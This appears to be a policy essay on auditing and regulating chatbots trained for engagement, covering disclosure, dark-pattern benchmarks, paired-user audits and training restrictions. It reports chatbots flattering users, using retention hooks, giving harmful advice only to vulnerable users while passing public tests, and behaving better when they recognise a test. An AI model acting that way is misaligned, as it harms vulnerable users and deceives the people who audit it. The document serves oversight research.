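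The rate of harmful replies is also harder to measure than the rate of prizes, because people disagree about whether a reply is harmful but not about whether a prize arrived. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked 27 clinicians to rate how concerning chatbots' replies were in simulated conversations about mental health. The correlation between two clinicians' ratings of the same replies was only 0.41.

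The right safety rating can also depend on the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language model score the safety of chatbots' advice on health and money. The same advice scored about 5 out of 7 when the scoring model had no information about the user, but about 3 when it was told that the user was highly vulnerable.

### What a company could disclose instead

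Some facts about a chatbot are the same for every user. Its maker knows which reactions it trained the chatbot on, how it chose between versions, what experiments it ran and when it changed the model.

Researchers proposed in 2022 that developers document what a system optimises in a "Reward Report". *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) argues that choosing what a system optimises carries its own risks and that regulators need to see that choice before release. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) provides a template in which developers record the goal, the period during which they optimise for it, and their reasons for retraining the system instead of leaving it fixed. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) favours these reports because developers would keep updating them after release and compare what the system does with what they expected.

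American consumer groups have proposed regular reports specifically for chatbots. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law, would require companies to assess their chatbots for risks and publish information about them every month. The Consumer Federation of America's version for Congress would add emotional dependence and compulsive use to the monthly assessment and require companies to publish information at least quarterly.

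The model law leaves the choice of metrics to a regulator and doesn't mention A/B tests or return visits. The regulator would be wise to add both, because a company could stop training on return visits and still release whichever version brings the most people back, which would favour some of the same behaviour. An adequate notice could be short. For example, a company might write that it trained a version partly on thumbs-up ratings and chose it over four others because more people came back the next day.

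A company that keeps its live experiments secret while they run could still tell users that it conducts them. It could also publish the length, size and results of each one afterwards, as Activision did with some of its matchmaking tests.

Giving notice of changes in behaviour is harder for a chatbot's maker than for a South Korean games company, which can announce new odds in advance because it sets them. The maker can announce that it has changed the training, but it may not know how the chatbot's behaviour has changed until users complain, as happened with GPT-4o.

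Companies could reasonably object that publishing a reward model or the data behind it would reveal trade secrets. That objection is weak against naming the signals used in training, because Meta and Chai Research have already published which user reactions they trained on and how much engagement rose. Regulators could inspect the reward model and data in confidence, as laboratories inspect the code of slot machines.

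It is less clear that disclosure would help users. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence. In its experiment, a chatbot tried to change people's opinions, and it persuaded them less when they knew that this was its purpose. The informed participants had to spend at least ten seconds on a page explaining the chatbot's methods, and then chatted beside a banner that read "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". Few companies would volunteer such a prominent warning, and a notice that a chatbot was trained on return visits would be much vaguer.

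A warning may not protect even a perfectly rational user. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) modelled users who knew that a chatbot might be telling them what they wanted to hear, but not how often. They quickly recognised a chatbot that did this too often, but could still spiral into false beliefs when the flattery was less obvious. Disclosure would probably be more useful to regulators and researchers, who could use it to decide what to test.

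### Benchmarks for dark patterns

The simplest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a method for scoring the replies. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts written to provoke six kinds of behaviour, including sycophancy and "user retention". It defines user retention as trying to make friends with the user, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. Three language models judged the replies. On average, the 14 chatbots tested showed the targeted behaviour in 48% of cases, and in 77% of the cases on user retention.

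*DarkBench+*, by Liu, Jing and colleagues, extended this to ten categories, 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English, and nearly 40 models. The average rate fell to just under 30%, but the rate for user retention remained above 70%.

Unlike the odds of a loot box, these percentages depend heavily on the test as well as the product. GPT-4o scored 84% for user retention on the first benchmark and 36% on the English part of the second. On the second, fewer than 2% of GPT-4o's English replies were rated sycophantic, although the model was notorious for flattery. The researchers may have tested different versions of GPT-4o, but they also used different prompts and judges.

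Other benchmarks sort the behaviour differently. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and Khan, 2025) covers seven kinds of harm from manipulative text, including emotional and economic harm. *CogManip* (2026) tests manipulation over several turns and criticises most safety benchmarks for scoring a single reply.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the most recent scores in *EUDAIMONIA*. They searched 3.2 million real users' messages to ChatGPT for ones that drew replies encouraging intimacy, dependence or needlessly long conversations. They kept 322 and added 647 rewritten messages. For each message, they listed the faults a reply might have, including an "engagement hook", a tactic that prolongs the conversation or encourages return visits beyond what the user asked for.

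| Benchmark | Newest models tested | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DarkBench | 2024 | 30% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 61% (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B) |
| DarkBench+, in English | 2025 | 12% (Claude Opus 4) | 44% (Gemma 3 27B) |
| EUDAIMONIA, first replies | September 2026 | 14% (Grok 4.7) | 67% (Grok 3) |

On EUDAIMONIA, GPT-6 Astra had 19.2% of the listed faults and Claude Opus 5.5 had 28.6%. Letting a model think longer before replying made no difference. Faults fell in the 19 months between Grok 3 and Grok 4.7, which suggests that a company can reduce them quickly.

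But Huang and colleagues listed a fault only if at least one of three older models had committed it in answer to the same message, so the 14% figure does not measure how often Grok 4.7 misbehaves in ordinary use. Grok 4.7 also did much worse on one fault than its average suggests, failing to make clear that it was an AI in 53% of the relevant cases.

A published benchmark is easy to game. Kran and colleagues suggest training models on DarkBench, which might improve the chatbots but would make DarkBench unreliable for testing them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) recommends publishing how a test works, who designed it and how they validated it, but not necessarily the questions still in use. Huang and colleagues withheld 229 longer conversations. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rates on these as well, so they probably hadn't just learned the public questions.

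Keeping test questions secret doesn't solve the problem of chatbots that target only some users, however. Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxicity on a chatbot that had learned to give harmful advice to 2% of its simulated users. Its scores were no different from before the training.

### Two users who differ in one respect

To detect targeting, a tester needs to compare how a chatbot treats different people. The cleanest way is to simulate pairs of users who are identical except for one vulnerability. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses this design to audit personalisation algorithms. It starts with 11 invented people and changes only the age, gender or location of each. For example, a man aged 30 to 49 becomes 65 or older.

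Testers could have two users ask a chatbot the same question, with one of them also seeming gullible. Williams and colleagues showed their trained chatbot descriptions of two such users, and it gave harmful encouragement only to the one described as gullible.

Suppose an auditor runs 200 pairs. In 30 of them only the vulnerable user gets a manipulative reply, and in 10 only the other user does. The remaining 160 pairs, in which both users or neither get one, provide no evidence about targeting. If vulnerability made no difference, the 40 uneven pairs should split about 20–20, and the vulnerable user would be the one manipulated in 30 or more of them in only about one in 900 audits.

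The two conversations diverge after the first reply, so the auditor also has to monitor how the simulated users behave. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) includes a check on whether they stay in character and respond to what the chatbot wrote. A simulated user can change their mind and still pass if they have a reason.

Weilnhammer and colleagues made a looser comparison across nine chatbots. They simulated users with five psychological vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or fear of abandonment, and six aims, such as getting approval for something risky. Replies to healthy simulated users with the same aims were significantly less concerning. A validating reply that is harmless to most people can reinforce a delusion, so this difference doesn't show that the chatbots had learned to target vulnerable users.

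*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of real users' conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika, and found signs that each responded differently depending on users' existing psychological risks and their bond with the chatbot. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory. A chatbot ought to be more careful with someone in distress, so an auditor has to show that vulnerable users are treated worse, not just differently.

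### How many test users it takes

An auditor who doesn't know which vulnerability to look for could recruit users at random. If the chatbot targets 2% of users, the chance that a group of n people includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. For a 95% chance,

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

so the auditor needs 149 people. That sounds manageable, but it only gets a targeted person into the room. If the chatbot manipulates such a person in half of their conversations, and everyone has one conversation, the auditor needs 299 people for a 95% chance of seeing it happen even once.

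One manipulative reply would also prove little. If judges flag 5% of conversations with ordinary users, some of them by mistake, the auditor should expect about seven of these false leads and three targeted users among 149 people. Even if the chatbot manipulated every targeted user, the share of conversations flagged would rise only from 5% to 6.9%. Detecting that rise with 80% power, using a one-sided test at the 5% significance level, would take about 900 people, assuming the auditor knows that the normal rate is 5%.

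Testing with paired users is far more efficient, but only if the auditor guesses the right vulnerability. If a chatbot had learned to exploit recently divorced people, a thousand pairs that differed only in age would not reveal this. Random recruitment doesn't depend on such a guess, but the recruits have to resemble the chatbot's real users. Simulated users come from a designer's list, so a set of 149 may not include anyone with the relevant weakness.

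### Comparing a model before and after training

A company can check for the effects of engagement training by comparing the model before and after it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared two small Meta models before and after researchers trained them to satisfy users. The share of replies with a deceptively positive claim rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the truth was unknown, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it was unfavourable.

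Results vary between models, so each company would need to run its own comparison. El and Zou reported that one model produced 188.6% more disinformation alongside a 7.5% gain in engagement on simulated social media, but the other model did not.

Some changes are too small to notice by reading replies. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and *Diff Mining* (2026) compares these probabilities before and after training. If training raises the chance that a chatbot answers a goodbye with "Wait" from 1% to 4%, a tester who reads 20 replies will probably see that answer once or not at all, but comparing the probabilities shows directly that it has become four times as likely. The method can reveal what a model learned even when it is run on text about unrelated subjects, which is useful if nobody knows what to look for.

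Comparing a chatbot before and after an update can't separate the effects of engagement training from those of other changes in the update. OpenAI had this problem with GPT-4o. The best solution is to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they learn from the engagement signal. This costs more, but it could show whether a behaviour came from that signal, which no test of the finished chatbot can show.

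Outsiders can't do any of this for most commercial chatbots, because they don't have the earlier model. Williams and colleagues add that testers should use conversations like those in the training data, since other prompts may not trigger what the chatbot learned. Only the company has the training data. These limits are a strong reason to give inspectors access to training records and earlier versions.

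### Long conversations and recognisable tests

Tests are usually much shorter than the relationships that worry regulators. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested conversations of at most ten turns, and the replies already grew more concerning as the conversations went on. In the longer conversations that Huang and colleagues withheld, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth place to 14th, mainly because it flattered users and imitated casual human speech much more often than in its first replies.

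Some real conversations are much longer than even these. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) includes people who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. When either the person or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Romance may keep people chatting, or people who were going to chat for hours anyway may be more likely to start a romance, and a ten-turn test can't show which explanation is right.

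Realistic simulated users also leave things out. Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal details to each request for advice, choosing details that professionals thought relevant or that users said they would mention. The advice still scored lower when the judge knew the user's whole situation. A simulated user who reveals every weakness in the first message therefore makes the test too easy for a chatbot that is meant to be careful, and perhaps also for one that has learned to exploit people.

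Researchers may not be testing the same chatbot that people use, because they normally send prompts straight to the model, without the company's private instructions or the memory of earlier chats. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares this method with testing the ChatGPT app and similar interfaces, which researchers almost never do.

Tests with simulated users don't show whether manipulation works on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) used human participants in Britain, India and the United States, and measured separately how often a model tried to manipulate them and whether their beliefs or decisions changed. A regulator needs both measures because a chatbot may constantly try to manipulate people and fail. However, researchers could not ethically recruit suicidal people to test whether a chatbot makes them worse.

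Models can sometimes recognise a test, and a model that behaves better when it does will get a misleadingly good score. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no sign that any chatbot had recognised their audit, and clinicians thought only 1% of the exchanges were clearly artificial. However, the audit covered models from 2025 and earlier, and a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

A chatbot that targets certain people can also pass a test without recognising that it is being tested. If the simulated users don't write like the people it has learned to exploit, it will treat them well, as it treats most of its real users. Inspectors should compare the test results with a random sample of real conversations, with names removed. If the chatbot flatters real users much more than simulated ones, the test has failed to show how it treats real users, whatever the reason.

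### Restricting engagement objectives

Because targeted manipulation is so hard to find, there is a good case for removing a chatbot's incentive to learn it. Regulators would bar companies from rewarding a chatbot during training for keeping people talking or bringing them back. Inspectors could check the training records for those rewards and wouldn't have to prove that any particular reply was manipulative.

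Paid raters could replace some of the lost feedback. They have biases too, and a chatbot can learn to flatter raters in general. But Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can't learn to exploit one rater's weaknesses. Users, by contrast, reveal a lot about themselves in conversation.

Most legislation has dealt with features instead. According to ITIF, Colorado prohibits unpredictably timed rewards that encourage engagement. The Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 4199 Markey Substitute as modified again* (2026) describes frequent push notifications as a manipulative way to keep chatbot users engaged.

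The model law from Winters and colleagues comes closer to regulating training, because it would require companies to get adults' consent before training on their data and would ban training on minors' data. But it defines training as the use of "input data", meaning what a user provides to the chatbot. A company could argue that users don't provide the length of their visits, because the company measures it. Choosing the chatbot version with the best retention isn't training under this definition either.

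The main objection to a ban is that engagement and satisfaction are hard to separate. People may send another message because they are enjoying the conversation or because the first answer was useless, and they may leave because they are annoyed or because they got what they needed. A company that ignored this behavior would find it harder to notice that its chatbot had become worse at helping people.

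Banning companies from training chatbots for engagement would not remove the danger if they could still train for satisfaction, because the models in *Machine Bullshit* became more deceptive when researchers trained them to satisfy users. Banning training on thumbs-ups as well would go too far, because people also use them to mark correct answers.

A narrower rule looks more promising. It could apply first to AI companions and forbid companies from rewarding individual replies for getting another message or a return visit. Companies could still use data on messages and return visits to find faults. If they also used the data to choose between versions of a chatbot, they would have to disclose that, and a regulator could then test the chosen version.
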